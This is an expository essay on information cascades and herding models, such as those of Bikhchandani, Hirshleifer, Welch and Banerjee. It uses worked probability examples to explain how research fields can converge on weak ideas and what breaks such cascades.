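# Information cascades and herding as explanations of how research communities hold on to weak ideas

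## What an information cascade is and what else makes researchers agree

An information cascade occurs when people do best to follow the choices others have already made, whatever their own evidence suggests. Economists developed the theory around 1990 with restaurants, share offerings and medical fashions in mind. It can also describe how a research field settles on a weak idea even though nobody in the field has reasoned badly.

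Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to work on a new idea. Her small test of it came out slightly wrong, so she has a weak doubt. Then she learns that two colleagues whose judgement she respects are already working on it. She cannot see what they found, but presumably each had some reason to start. Their two choices outweigh her one small test, so she joins them. A fourth researcher now sees three people at work. If he thinks carefully, he will realise that the third would have joined whatever her test had shown, so he learns nothing from her choice. He therefore has the same two early choices to go on as she did, plus his own small test, and he joins too. So does everyone after him, up to the fiftieth researcher. If most of the fifty tests came out slightly wrong, together they were strong evidence against the idea, but each researcher saw only their own result.

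The result of the small test is the researcher's *private signal*, something she knows from her own checking that others cannot see directly. Her *action* is the visible choice to join the work. The *public belief* is the probability that a rational observer would give the idea from the visible history alone. It rises when each of the first two people joins but does not change when the third does. From the third person onwards, the field is in an *information cascade*: the best choice no longer depends on the chooser's private signal, so later people learn nothing new from it. A *herd* is a broader term for any run in which everyone acts alike from some point on, whatever the cause. The popular idea may still be true in either case. In the simplest model, a cascade settles on the better option more often than not, but very little evidence is enough to start one.

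### Herds that are not cascades

If all fifty researchers had posted their test results, latecomers could add them up, the total would eventually point to the right answer, and everyone would agree on it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of this research, uses this case as its benchmark. A herd still forms, but learning never stops because each new result adds to the evidence everyone can see.

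*Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 1996) proved that herds can form without cascades even when people see only each other's actions. Whether a cascade forms depends on how strong a private signal can be. If every researcher has some small chance of finding a result damning enough to outweigh the crowd, her choice still depends on what she found. People may go on joining the crowd for years because nobody happens to find such a result, and each new arrival adds a little information by showing that this person also found nothing damning enough to stay out.

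Conversely, a topic may become so crowded that the next researcher stays out even though her own test went well. She would make this choice regardless of her private signal, so it is a cascade by the definition, even though it breaks the run of researchers entering the topic.

This limits what a citation count can prove. Citations, grants and hires are actions, and a long run of similar actions is a herd, but the run alone cannot show whether researchers had stopped using their private signals. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) addressed this by asking their subjects what they believed as well as watching what they chose, but a historian of a research field can rarely do both.

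### Where the theory came from

Three papers of 1992 set out the theory. Welch (1992), in *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades*, modelled investors who buy newly issued shares one after another. Later buyers quickly reach the point where they ignore their own information and imitate earlier ones, so an offering succeeds or fails fast. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, arrived at much the same mechanism independently, and listed academics who pick a "hot" topic among his everyday cases of going with the crowd. (His "herd behavior" is essentially what later writers call a cascade.)

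Banerjee's best-known illustration has 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51 per cent chance that restaurant A is the better one, and each person also has a private signal of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A happens to choose first. The second person's signal for B cancels out the first person's choice, so she relies on the initial 51 per cent and goes to A. She would have chosen A with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All 100 eat at A. If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have gone to B and so would everyone after. Banerjee called the harm to those who choose after her a "herd externality".

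Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch took the idea furthest in the third paper, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). They wanted to explain why mass behaviour so often flips. Under older explanations, such as punishment of deviants, conformity becomes more robust as the crowd grows. A cascade does not, because people who join after it starts add no information, so a million followers are no better evidence than the first few choices. Such a cascade is *fragile*, meaning that one more public signal could break it, even if that signal is no better than one person's private signal.

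The first example in the original paper on information cascades is the paper's own submission to journals. No referee judges quality perfectly, so a referee who learns that another journal has rejected the paper should lean towards rejection. A third referee who learns of two rejections should lean further. Only rejections can cascade here, because the first acceptance ends the process.

Later in the paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues spend one paragraph on scientific theories. They point out that few people have examined the evidence that the earth is round, and that even among physicists, few can check the evidence on every major theory. People therefore have to accept others' overall decisions instead of examining their arguments, so they expect the adoption of a theory to depend on "the reputation of its early exponents". This follows from their model, in which a cascade starts at once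 if the first person to choose is visibly better informed than everyone else, because the second person does best to copy her.

They offered this as an expectation, with no data on any theory, and the round earth is an odd example of it. That belief is not fragile. One contrary measurement from a competent stranger would persuade almost nobody, because the evidence is enormous and open to anyone. Most people who accept it show *deference*, meaning that they hold the conclusion because people who checked it do. A new idea with little evidence and a famous first advocate would fit the theory much better.

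### How well research fits the model

Bikhchandani and colleagues gave conditions for treating a case as a cascade: people choose in sequence, they combine their own information with what earlier people did, they rely more on others' actions than on what others say, and no sanctions or payoff externalities force them to conform.

Research meets the first two conditions well enough. Papers, grants and appointments have dates, and the model does not require a strict order. Researchers adopt an idea by working on it, citing it with approval, funding it or teaching it, and they mostly reject it by passing it over. The model fits rejection less well, because a researcher who tries an idea for a month and drops it usually leaves no trace, whereas later diners can see who went to the other restaurant. Observers who don't correct for these missing rejections will overestimate support for the idea.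 They may also mistake critics' citations for support.

The condition about actions and talk is harder to judge. Scientists publish data and arguments, so Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, model them as sharing evidence directly. Bikhchandani and colleagues thought the condition less important than the others, because people give actions more weight than words. Who is right depends on how people read papers. Someone who works through the data receives the author's signal, while someone who only notices that a respected group has published on the topic sees little more than an action. Neither reader learns of doubts the author left out of the paper. So the cascade model should fit best where checking is hard, as with long proofs, very large experiments or speculative arguments that can't be tested quickly.

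Researchers also differ in what an idea is worth to them. A method that suits a theorist may be useless to an experimenter, so one's choice is a weaker guide for the other. The 1992 paper predicted that cascades would start later, and less often, where people value ideas differently.

The last condition clearly fails for researchers, because they need jobs, grants and colleagues. All of these can make agreement attractive, whether or not anyone learns from it.

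### Other reasons why researchers agree

Researchers may agree simply because the evidence is good and they have seen it. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, use "herding" only for similarity that people bring about by influencing one another, and exclude cases where a common outside factor acts on each person separately. Chemists who all read the same decisive experiment and drew the same conclusion would not be herding under this definition. Anyone who claims that a field is in a cascade must first rule out the possibility that its members are each responding to the same good evidence.

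A *payoff externality* is a gain or loss from an action that depends on how many others take it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Early chance events can commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily the efficient one, and ordinary taxes or subsidies do not easily dislodge it. A popular research topic can improve in the same way, as it acquires shared software, datasets, reviewers who understand the work, and funders who recognise the name. A researcher may then have good reason to join a crowded programme even if she thinks its central idea is probably wrong and infers nothing from other people's choices.

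In *reputational herding*, people go along with others to protect their own standing. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers may ignore substantive private information and copy other managers because the labour market is judging them. Each manager in the model is either smart or dumb and does not know which. Smart managers receive informative signals, dumb ones receive noise, and the market revises its opinion of a manager after seeing the choice and the outcome. In the original version, smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, so two managers who contradict each other both look less able. The second manager therefore has a motive to copy the first even when her own signal favours a different choice.

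Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment published under the same title, found that reputational herding doesn't require these shared errors except in a special case. Once the first manager has invested, success looks more likely, so a second manager with a bad signal may still expect to look smarter by investing. They also showed that reputational and informational herding can each occur without the other, but that both produce the same choices when signals are independent and two-valued and payoffs are suitably matched. In that case, an observer who sees only the choices could not tell whether researchers imitate each other because they think the others are right or because it helps their careers.

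Some people simply dislike standing apart. Weatherall and O'Connor model this with scientists who choose between two practices, A and B, where B in fact succeeds slightly more often. Each scientist scores practice A as

$$u_A = k(a - b) + e_A,$$

where $e_A$ is her estimate of A's success rate, $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of her neighbours who used A and B in the last round, and $k$ is the strength of her wish to conform. She scores B the same way with $a$ and $b$ swapped. Take a scientist who puts A's success rate at 0.50 and B's at 0.55, has four neighbours who all use A, and has a mild $k$ of 0.02. A scores 0.58 and B scores 0.47. She uses A while believing B to be better, which never happens in a cascade.

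Charles Maitland, Lady Mary Wortley Montagu's physician, may have been a real example of conformity. He oversaw her son's inoculation against smallpox in Turkey in the early 1700s and knew that the procedure worked, but he still hesitated to perform it in front of fellow doctors in England. Weatherall and O'Connor concede that nobody can be sure conformity was the reason, and fear for his reputation would explain the hesitation just as well.

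*Cumulative advantage* is the tendency of attention and credit to go to those who already have them. The sociologist Robert Merton described it in scientists in 1968 and called it the Matthew effect: a well-known scientist gets more recognition than an unknown one for comparable work. An idea can benefit in the same way, because people read what they have heard of and never look at its rivals. Salganik, Dodds and Watts showed how much early luck can affect the popularity of music. They ran several separate online markets in which people could see what others had downloaded, and the popularity rankings of the same songs correlated only weakly between markets. Bikhchandani and colleagues, in their 2021 survey, consider this consistent with cascades, but it is equally consistent with listeners trying whatever was near the top of the list.

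| Cause of agreement | Private doubts | New evidence | Separate communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | Can be common; people sincerely overrule them | A small public signal can reverse the choice | May settle on different ideas |
| Good shared evidence | Fade as results come in | Moves opinion in proportion to its strength | Agree in the end |
| Payoff externality | Can be common, but the benefits of company outweigh them | Little effect while those benefits last | May differ, and stay different |
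| Reputational herding | People hold them and hide them from evaluators | Fragile in the simplest model, rigid where dissent brings punishment | May differ |
| Taste for conformity | People hold them knowingly and act against them | Can change beliefs without changing practice | May differ; one community can also split |
| Cumulative advantage | Seldom form, since few people examine the rivals | Counts for more when it comes from someone prominent | May differ, with luck deciding much of the ranking |

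Comparing separate communities is a good way to test whether researchers agree because of shared evidence, but it reveals little about the other causes. If two groups that do not read each other reach the same view, that supports the view, though two cascades can also agree by luck. If the groups differ, the other five causes remain possible. Arthur had already made the general point for technologies, that small accidents do not always average out, in his earlier working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

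Researchers' private doubts are better for telling the causes apart, provided someone asks about them in the right way. In a cascade, a researcher's final opinion differs from her *independent impression*, the view she would hold on her own evidence alone. She would report both honestly, even in public. She might say that her own test went badly but that she still thinks the idea is probably right. A researcher who is protecting her reputation would give one final opinion to a hiring committee and a different one in an anonymous questionnaire.

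A cascade alone does not easily explain decades of error, because if a field's agreement rests on two or three early choices, a modest public result should be enough to make people consult their own signals again. A weak idea that has outlived many contrary results therefore probably has some other support. A cascade may still have played a part, since real cases usually mix several causes, as Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledged in 1992. A few early choices could determine which idea a field adopts, and payoff externalities from the jobs, software and grants that grow up around it could then keep it in place long after the original reasons have stopped persuading anyone.

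## How a few early choices decide what everyone does

The choices of two people can be enough to settle what a whole field does. Bikhchandani and colleagues built the simplest model of this in 1992, and almost all later work in the theory is a variation on it.

An idea is either sound or unsound, and everyone starts out thinking the two equally likely. Researchers decide one after another whether to adopt or reject it. Before choosing, each runs a private test that gives a good or a bad result. A sound idea gives a good result with probability $p$, and an unsound idea gives a bad result with probability $p$, where $p$ is more than one half and the same for everyone. Nobody's result depends on anyone else's. Each researcher sees what all the earlier ones chose, but not their test results, and wants only to be right. A researcher who finds the two choices equally attractive tosses a fair coin.

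### One researcher at a time

Take $p = 0.6$, so each test is somewhat better than a guess. The odds are the chance that the idea is sound divided by the chance that it isn't. A good result multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a bad result divides them by 1.5.

The first researcher can rely only on her own test. If the result is good, she gives the idea a 60 per cent chance and adopts it. If it is bad, she rejects it. Everyone can therefore infer her result from her choice.

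Suppose she adopts. If the second researcher also gets a good result, the odds rise to 2.25, or 69 per cent, and he adopts too. If his result is bad, it cancels hers and returns him to even odds, so he tosses the coin. Onlookers learn less from his choice than from hers. If he rejects, they know that he had a bad result, and the public belief returns to 50 per cent. If he adopts, he may have had a good result, or a bad one and a coin that came up heads. He adopts with probability 0.8 if the idea is sound (0.6 plus half of 0.4) and 0.7 if it is unsound (0.4 plus half of 0.6). His adoption therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.7, and the public belief rises from 60 per cent to 63 per cent.

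The third researcher sees that the first two have adopted the idea. She would put the chance that the idea is sound at 72 per cent if her own result were good and 53 per cent if it were bad. She adopts the idea in either case, so the cascade has begun.

The same thing happens for any $p$ above one half. After two adoptions the public odds are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1+p}{2-p}.$$

The first fraction is the strength of one good result. The second is the added strength of the second adoption, and it is greater than 1 whenever $p$ is greater than one half. The two adoptions together are therefore always a little stronger as evidence than one contrary result, so the third researcher adopts even if her own test goes the other way.

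If the first two researchers choose differently, their results cancel and the third decides as though nobody had chosen. The only part of the history that matters is therefore the difference between the number of adoptions and rejections. If they are tied, a researcher follows her own result. If one choice leads by one, she makes that choice when her result agrees with it and tosses a coin when it doesn't. A lead of two for either choice starts a cascade.

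Suppose a hundred more researchers adopt the idea. The public belief stays at 63 per cent because they are all in the cascade, though a reader who counted every adopter as new evidence would be far more confident. If the idea is unsound, about sixty of the hundred had a bad result and about forty a good one. Pooling these results would move the odds from 1.7 to 1 in favour of the idea to roughly 1,900 to 1 against it. But nobody pools them, so all hundred keep working on an idea that each thinks has at best a 72 per cent chance of being sound.

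More elaborate tests raise this ceiling less than one might hope. In a later version of their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a "Two-Signal Principle", which says that if each person's evidence has a maximum strength, the public belief never reflects more than two pieces of evidence of that strength. At $p = 0.6$, this would cap the public belief at 69 per cent, whatever the size of the field.

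### How often the cascade is right

Suppose the idea is sound. Both of the first two researchers adopt it with probability $p(1+p)/2$, since the first needs a good result and the second needs either a good result or a lucky coin. They split with probability $p(1-p)$. After a split everything begins again, so the chance $C$ that the field ends up in the correct cascade must satisfy

$$C = \frac{p(1+p)}{2} + p(1-p)\,C, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad C = \frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}.$$

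The chance is the same, by symmetry, when the idea is unsound and the correct cascade is rejection. The table compares this chance with what a field could achieve by collecting 101 test results and going with the majority.

| Accuracy of one test ($p$) | Chance that the cascade is correct | Chance that a majority of 101 results is correct | Chance that a cascade has begun after two people |
|---|---|---|---|
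| 0.51 | 0.513 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.753 | over 0.999 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.857 | over 0.999 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.940 | over 0.999 | 0.91 |

At $p = 0.6$, a researcher who ignored her colleagues would be right 60 per cent of the time. Watching them raises this to 63 per cent, and pooling their results would raise it to 98 per cent. Each person is therefore right to follow the crowd, but the group leaves nearly all of its information unused. Bikhchandani and colleagues measure the gain from imitation as a share of the possible improvement, from the accuracy of a single test up to certainty. That share is about 8 per cent at $p = 0.6$, and it stays below half however accurate the tests are.

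The coin toss causes some of the waste. At $p = 0.6$, nearly a third of adoption cascades begin with one good result, one bad result and a toss that favoured adoption. In the later version of the survey, undecided people follow their own result instead, so the second researcher's choice always reveals what he found. Cascades then start more slowly (52 per cent have begun after two people, instead of 76 per cent), and they are right 69 per cent of the time. Even so, almost a third of fields would settle on the wrong answer for good, and adding more researchers would not help.

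### Why weak evidence hardly delays a cascade

Researchers copy each other even when nobody's evidence is much good. When tests are barely better than guesses, a cascade has begun after two people about 75 per cent of the time, as the last column of the table shows.

The two researchers avoid a cascade only if they get opposite results and the coin toss then leads them to choose differently. This happens with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most one quarter. For ten people to choose without starting a cascade, this must happen in five pairs in a row. With $p$ near one half, the probability of that is $0.25^5$, or about 0.001. On average, fewer than three people choose before a cascade starts.

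Researchers can agree quickly even when tests are poor, because each compares the crowd's evidence with their own. Two adoptions are then weak evidence for an idea, but a researcher's own bad result is even weaker evidence against it. Stronger tests do speed up agreement slightly, as Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed out, but they improve its accuracy much more. In the model, a field whose ideas are nearly impossible to test should agree almost as quickly as a field with excellent tests, but it should be right only slightly more often than a coin toss would be. Quick agreement is therefore poor evidence that the members of a field had good reasons.

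The lead-of-two rule holds only when good and bad results are equally informative, and often they aren't. *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025) works out the general case, in which one adoption counts for as much as $a$ rejections, and $a$ depends on how often sound and unsound ideas pass the test. Suppose that sound ideas pass 60 per cent of the time and unsound ones only 10 per cent. A pass multiplies the odds that the idea is sound by 6, while a failure divides them by just 2.25, so one adoption outweighs two rejections. If the first researcher adopts the idea, everyone follows her. If she rejects it, the next researcher still relies on his own test, and it takes three rejections in a row to start a cascade of rejection. A field with such demanding tests would be quick to take up an idea and slower to drop one. The rule can also fail when tests have more than two possible results,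 because two adoptions in a row may not be enough to make someone with an especially bad result ignore it.

### Why the order matters

Suppose four groups test an idea, and two get good results and two get bad ones. If the groups with good results choose first, the other two ignore their own bad results and all four adopt the idea. If the groups with bad results choose first, all four reject it. The evidence is the same in both cases, and only the order of the choices differs. In a real field, that order might depend on which group had a student free that term.

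The 1992 paper warns historians that where chance early events produced a mass behaviour, looking for a grand cause can be futile. The warning is fair, but it does not justify assuming that a popular idea became popular by accident. A cascade at $p = 0.9$ depends just as much on the first few choices, and it is right 94 per cent of the time.

Arbitrary head starts affect which papers get read, at least among AI agents. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) credited randomly chosen economics papers with five early selections. AI agents then picked those papers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent without the head start.

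### A first mover with a reputation

So far all the researchers have been equally good. Suppose instead that the first researcher's test is right 61 per cent of the time, everyone else's is right 60 per cent of the time, and the others know this. When the second researcher's result disagrees with her choice, he now follows her instead of tossing a coin. This starts a cascade in which everyone copies her, so the field is right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent if she had been no better than her colleagues.

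Later researchers do better when the first researcher is slightly less accurate. If her test is right 59 per cent of the time, the second researcher trusts his own result whenever it conflicts with hers. Both choices then reveal what each researcher's own test showed, and later researchers end up right 66 per cent of the time. Making the first researcher two percentage points more accurate therefore lowers the accuracy of everyone after the second by about five points. The loss grows the more others overestimate her ability.

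In this model, whether the others follow the first mover depends on how accurate they *believe* she is. If they think she is right 65 per cent of the time and the true figure is 55, they all follow her and are right 55 per cent of the time. At $p = 0.6$, following her helps the field only if she is right more than about 63 per cent of the time. If she is right 80 per cent of the time, the whole field is too, though the followers could have done much better by pooling their own tests. So a field that follows a famous pioneer may be acting sensibly, and the result may even be good, but its agreement is no more evidence than the pioneer's judgement alone.

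When people can choose when to act, the best-informed person is also likely to go first, because people with worse information gain more from waiting to see what others do. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss a model by Zhang (1997) in which nobody knows how good anyone else's information is. Everyone waits, but people with better information wait less. Once the best-informed person acts, everyone else immediately does the same. Observers would see a long delay and then a rush of people making the same choice, all based on one person's information.

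Anyone who wants to promote an idea can therefore try to win over the respected people who choose early. The 1992 paper recommends this strategy for good causes, such as getting a village to adopt better sanitation, but it would work just as well for a bad idea. The paper also concedes that it is often unrealistic for the first mover to decide everything. With more varied evidence, she would have disproportionate influence, but others could still choose differently.

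### When early news does harm

A public report can have the same effect as the famous pioneer. Suppose that before anyone has chosen, a report appears that is right 61 per cent of the time, while each private test is right 60 per cent of the time. Even the first researcher then ignores her own result if it contradicts the report. Everyone follows the report, so their choices reveal nothing about their private results, and each of them is right 61 per cent of the time. That is one percentage point better than the first two researchers would have done without the report, but worse than everyone after them would have done.

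Public evidence does harm when it is just strong enough to make people disregard their own. A weaker report would have helped. One that is right only 55 per cent of the time is too weak to outweigh anybody's own test, but it settles cases in which researchers would otherwise have tossed a coin, and so raises the accuracy of later choices from 63 to about 65 per cent. A report that is right 80 per cent of the time also helps, because its accuracy is well above 63 per cent.

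With more than two possible test results, though, even a report that carries very little information can do harm. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved this with an example in which a test can come out bad, middling or good, and adopting the idea is worthwhile only if the chance that it is sound exceeds 55.5 per cent. A middling result puts the chance at 56 per cent, so the first researcher adopts the idea unless her result is bad. If she rejects it, the second researcher knows that her result was bad.

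Then they add a public report that is right 51 per cent of the time. If the report is unfavourable, a middling result leaves only a 55.0 per cent chance that the idea is sound, and the first researcher rejects it. Her rejection could now follow from either a bad result or a middling one, so the second researcher learns much less from it, while he gains only a little evidence from the report. His expected gain falls by about a quarter, from 0.0425 to 0.0311, on a scale where a sound idea is worth 1. The example only works if the middling result would fall just above the bar without the report, so it proves that early disclosure *can* do harm but not that it usually does.

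The paper uses health advice as an example. Early reports that oat bran lowers cholesterol set off a fad, a contrary study ended it, and a third study found the bran moderately effective after all. The paper questions whether health authorities should hurry to publish sketchy findings. The same doubt would apply to a preliminary result that a prominent laboratory announces before other groups have formed a view. It does not apply once a cascade is under way, because people's choices then reveal nothing new and any public evidence is a gain.

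Sato and Shimizu (2025), in *Value of Information in Social Learning*, asked when better private evidence leaves every person in the queue at least as well off, whatever decision they face. If people could see each other's evidence, any improvement would do this. When they see only each other's choices, no improvement guarantees it if the improved evidence still allows cascades. But in the model with two test results and two choices, better tests help or at least do no harm, apart from exceptional cases. In that model, a choice reveals either the chooser's exact result or nothing, so it can't become only partly informative, as the first researcher's rejection did in the oat-bran paper's example.

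### Banerjee's version, with many options

A choice between "adopt" and "reject" suits a field deciding on one idea, but researchers often face a wide range of possible ideas, most of which nobody has thought of. The model Banerjee published in the same year is closer to this situation. Its options are all the points on a line from 0 to 1. Exactly one is correct and earns a reward, and the others earn nothing, however close they are to it.

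Each person has a hunch with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise has no idea which option is right. A hunch points to one option on a line. It is correct with probability $\beta$, and if it is wrong, it could point anywhere on the line. People choose in turn, and they see earlier choices but not whether they were based on hunches.

Imagine researchers looking for the cause of a disease. The first to have a hunch follows it. The next has a different hunch, which is exactly as likely to be right, and Banerjee assumes that she sticks with her own. Several researchers may in this way back several different causes. Then someone arrives with no hunch. He can do no better than copy one of them, and by convention he picks the highest option on the line. (If there is nobody to copy, he picks 0, so others can tell that he knew nothing.)

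One option now has two backers, and from here on even people with their own hunches join it. A newcomer knows that the first backer acted on a hunch as good as hers. The second backer may have had no hunch and copied the first, but he may also have had the same hunch independently, which could happen only if the hunch was right. Even a small chance that he had his own hunch makes the option with two backers the better bet.

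A newcomer departs from the crowd only when her hunch matches another option that somebody has already chosen. On a continuous line, two wrong hunches have no chance of coinciding, so a match proves that the option is correct. She takes it, and everyone follows her. The crowd can therefore recover from a mistake only if somebody chose the right option before the crowd formed.

The chance of that follows directly. The first hunch must be wrong, with probability $1-\beta$. Any number of further people with wrong hunches may follow, each with probability $\alpha(1-\beta)$, until a person without one arrives, with probability $1-\alpha$. Adding up all the possible lengths of this run gives

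$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}{1-\alpha(1-\beta)}.$$

Consider a model in which half of all researchers have a hunch about the cause they are looking for, and a tenth of those hunches are right. If a thousand researchers worked in isolation, about fifty would find the cause. If they watch each other, there is an 82 per cent chance that nobody finds it, and adding another million researchers would not change this. If nine in ten had hunches of the same poor quality, the chance of failure would fall to 47 per cent. Crowds form around the first person who has no hunch, so a field that attracts many such people early on is in more danger than one that attracts people whose hunches are often wrong.

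Banerjee's model is bleaker than the binary model, in which the field always considers both possibilities and ends up right more often than not. If good hunches are rare enough in Banerjee's model, the field can fail almost every time because it never considers the right answer. His model seems to suit me-too research, while the binary model suits a single yes-or-no question. It also describes neglected ideas better than discredited ones.

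A continuous range of choices normally prevents herding. If researchers were estimating a quantity and each published her best estimate, every new measurement would shift the published figure slightly. Later researchers could work out what each had measured, and the estimates would converge on the truth. Banerjee gave an example of this kind. Herds still form in his model, where choices are also continuous, because a near miss is worth nothing. A researcher gains nothing by moving a little way from the crowd towards her own hunch, so she either joins the crowd completely or leaves it, and others cannot tell from her choice what she knew.

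Adding a few more options to the binary model does not reliably help either. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with $p = 0.7$ in which the penalty is the square of the distance between a person's choice and the truth. If the only choices are 0 and 1, the first researcher follows her test and expects a penalty of 0.3. If she may also choose one half, that choice guarantees a penalty of 0.25, so she hedges whatever her test says. Her choice therefore tells the second researcher nothing about her test result, and he hedges too, as does everyone after him. Similarly, if researchers can always choose to "explore the idea further", they might never learn what their colleagues know.

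Banerjee also considered whether rewarding originality would break up the crowd, and he named academia as a place where being first matters most. In his model, the first person to choose the correct option gets a larger prize than those who choose it later. People with their own hunches then hold out longer, giving in only when more than $k^*$ people have backed the leading option. $k^*$ grows as the followers' share of the prize shrinks. But if followers get nearly as much as the pioneer, $k^*$ stays at one and the crowd forms at the same point as before.

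## What breaks a cascade and when none forms

In the binary model, a cascade lasts forever, but only because no new evidence reaches the field after it begins. Bikhchandani and colleagues define a cascade as fragile if one public result, of the same quality as a single private test, could make the next person's choice depend on their own result again. A fragile cascade can still last for decades if no such result comes out. When a cascade breaks, people start using their own evidence again, but they don't necessarily change their minds.

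### One contrary result

A single public test result can break a cascade, however many people have joined it. In the earlier example, where every test is right 60 per cent of the time, two early adoptions put the public odds at 1.71 to 1 in favour of the idea. Everyone since has adopted it regardless of their own result, so their choices have not changed the odds. If a laboratory then runs one more test of the same kind and publicly posts a bad result, the odds fall to 1.14 to 1. A good result from the next researcher's own test would bring the odds back up to 1.71, and she would adopt the idea. A bad one would lower them to 0.76, and she would reject it. Because her choice again depends on her own result, others can learn from it.

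Weaker evidence would also break the cascade, as Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992, and in this example it can be much weaker. The cascade holds while the public odds stay above 1.5 to 1, and a report that is right just over 53 per cent of the time can bring them below that. If each test were right 90 per cent of the time, the report would have to be right about 63 per cent of the time.

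A broken cascade often re-forms, though. In the example, a single new adoption restarts it, while a cascade of rejection starts only when new rejections outnumber new adoptions by two. If the idea is unsound, the field switches to rejecting it after 47 per cent of breaks and returns to adopting it after the other 53 per cent. If the idea is sound, the field wrongly abandons it after 21 per cent of breaks. An unsound idea therefore has about a one-in-seven chance of outlasting three contrary results, provided they appear far enough apart for the cascade to re-form each time. If all three came out together, the field would drop the idea at once.

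Given enough time, public evidence breaks a wrong cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of making a few test results public when tests are right 75 per cent of the time. By the thousandth person, the chance of being in the correct cascade is 81 per cent with no public results, 86 per cent with an average of one, and 98 per cent with an average of ten. Their proof that the field eventually gets it right assumes that the public results are independent and get published whatever they show, so it does not cover a field that publishes its successes but not its failures.

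Public evidence can also make a cascade sturdier. In the 60 per cent example, one good public result raises the odds to 2.57 to 1. A single bad result afterwards only brings them back to 1.71 to 1, and people still ignore their own tests, so the cascade is no longer fragile by the exact definition.

### Newcomers who don't follow

A newcomer with better evidence than everyone else can break a cascade by acting on it. In the example, she needs a test that is right more than 63 per cent of the time. Suppose hers is right 70 per cent of the time and the others know it. If her result is bad, she rejects the idea, the public odds fall to 0.73, and the next researcher has reason to use his own result. If her result is good, she joins, and the public belief rises from 63 to 80 per cent. Her joining is the first since the second researcher's to give the others new information, though an onlooker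 might take her for one more follower.

Others may be able to recognise a well-informed person even if they don't know her credentials. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss a model by Callander and Hörner (2009) in which some people have better information than others, but nobody can see who does. Someone who goes against a crowd probably had a strong reason, so an observer who sees only how many people chose each option may sometimes do best to side with the minority.

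A dissenter can break a cascade without knowing more than the others, as long as she thinks she does. Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, studied people who overrate their own information and so ignore the herd. These people help everyone who comes later, because their choices reveal what they privately know, but they make more mistakes and fail more often themselves. In the 60 per cent example, a researcher who always trusts her own test during a cascade is right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent if she followed the crowd. If the first ten researchers all did this, and the rest knew it, the field's chance of ending in the correct cascade would rise from 63 to 76 per cent.

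A group can have too many people who trust their own tests over the prevailing view. Bernardo and Welch found that the best proportion of such people balances what others learn from them against how often they fail. If everyone trusted only their own test, nobody would learn from anyone else. Dissent also has to depend on evidence, because a researcher who rejects every popular idea on principle gives her colleagues no information about any particular one.

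### When the truth may have changed

A cascade can break without any new evidence if people suspect that circumstances have changed. In a worked example from the 1992 paper, each test is right 90 per cent of the time, and a hundred people have already chosen, so a cascade is almost certainly under way. Just before the 101st person chooses, there is a 10 per cent chance that the right choice is redrawn at random, with both possibilities equally likely, so there is a 5 per cent chance that it changes. Everyone knows that a redraw was possible but not whether it happened.

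Suppose the cascade was one of adoption. Before the possible change it had a 94 per cent chance of being right. Afterwards the figure is 89.6 per cent, which is just below the accuracy of a single test. If person 101 gets a bad result, she now gives the idea a 48.8 per cent chance and rejects it. If person 102 also gets a bad result, he rejects it too, and a cascade of rejection begins. The chance of two bad results in a row is

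$$0.8956 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1044 \times 0.9^2 \approx 0.0935.$$

The first term covers the case where adoption is still right and both tests mislead, and the second covers the case where adoption is wrong and both tests show it. Behaviour flips with a probability of at least 0.0935, nearly twice the probability that the right choice has changed. (Counting slower reversals, in which a good result comes between the bad ones, the figure is about 0.103.)

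Most such flips are improvements, although Bikhchandani and colleagues call them fads and describe them as "seemingly whimsical". About half of the 0.0935 probability of a flip comes from cascades that were wrong from the start, which people reconsider because the right choice may have changed. Another two fifths comes from cases where the right choice did change. People abandon a choice that was still right in only about a tenth of flips.

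The example also assumes a chance of change barely high enough to break the cascade. With tests of accuracy $p$, person 101 uses her own result only if the chance of a fresh draw is greater than $p(1-p)$. That threshold is 9 per cent here, and the example assumes a chance of 10 per cent. With tests that are right 60 per cent of the time, the chance would have to be above 24 per cent, so a vague rumour of change would not be enough.

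In that example the truth can change only once. Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998), in *Social learning in a changing world*, let it change with a small probability $\varepsilon$ after every choice. Nobody in a cascade adds information, and what the early choices revealed becomes less relevant as time passes, so the public belief drifts back towards 50 per cent. At some point a private result matters again and the cascade ends, without any outside shock. The longest a cascade can last is about

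$$\frac{\log\bigl(1-2p(1-p)\bigr)}{\log(1-2\varepsilon)}$$

choices. If the truth changes once in a hundred choices on average, this comes to 32 people when tests are right 60 per cent of the time, and about 10 when they are right 90 per cent of the time. Poor evidence makes for longer cascades because it takes a staler public belief before a weak test can compete with it. If the truth changes only once in a thousand choices, the limit at 60 per cent accuracy is about 327 people. At the other extreme, if $\varepsilon$ lies between $p(1-p)$ and one half, the old choices lose their value so fast that no cascade forms at all.

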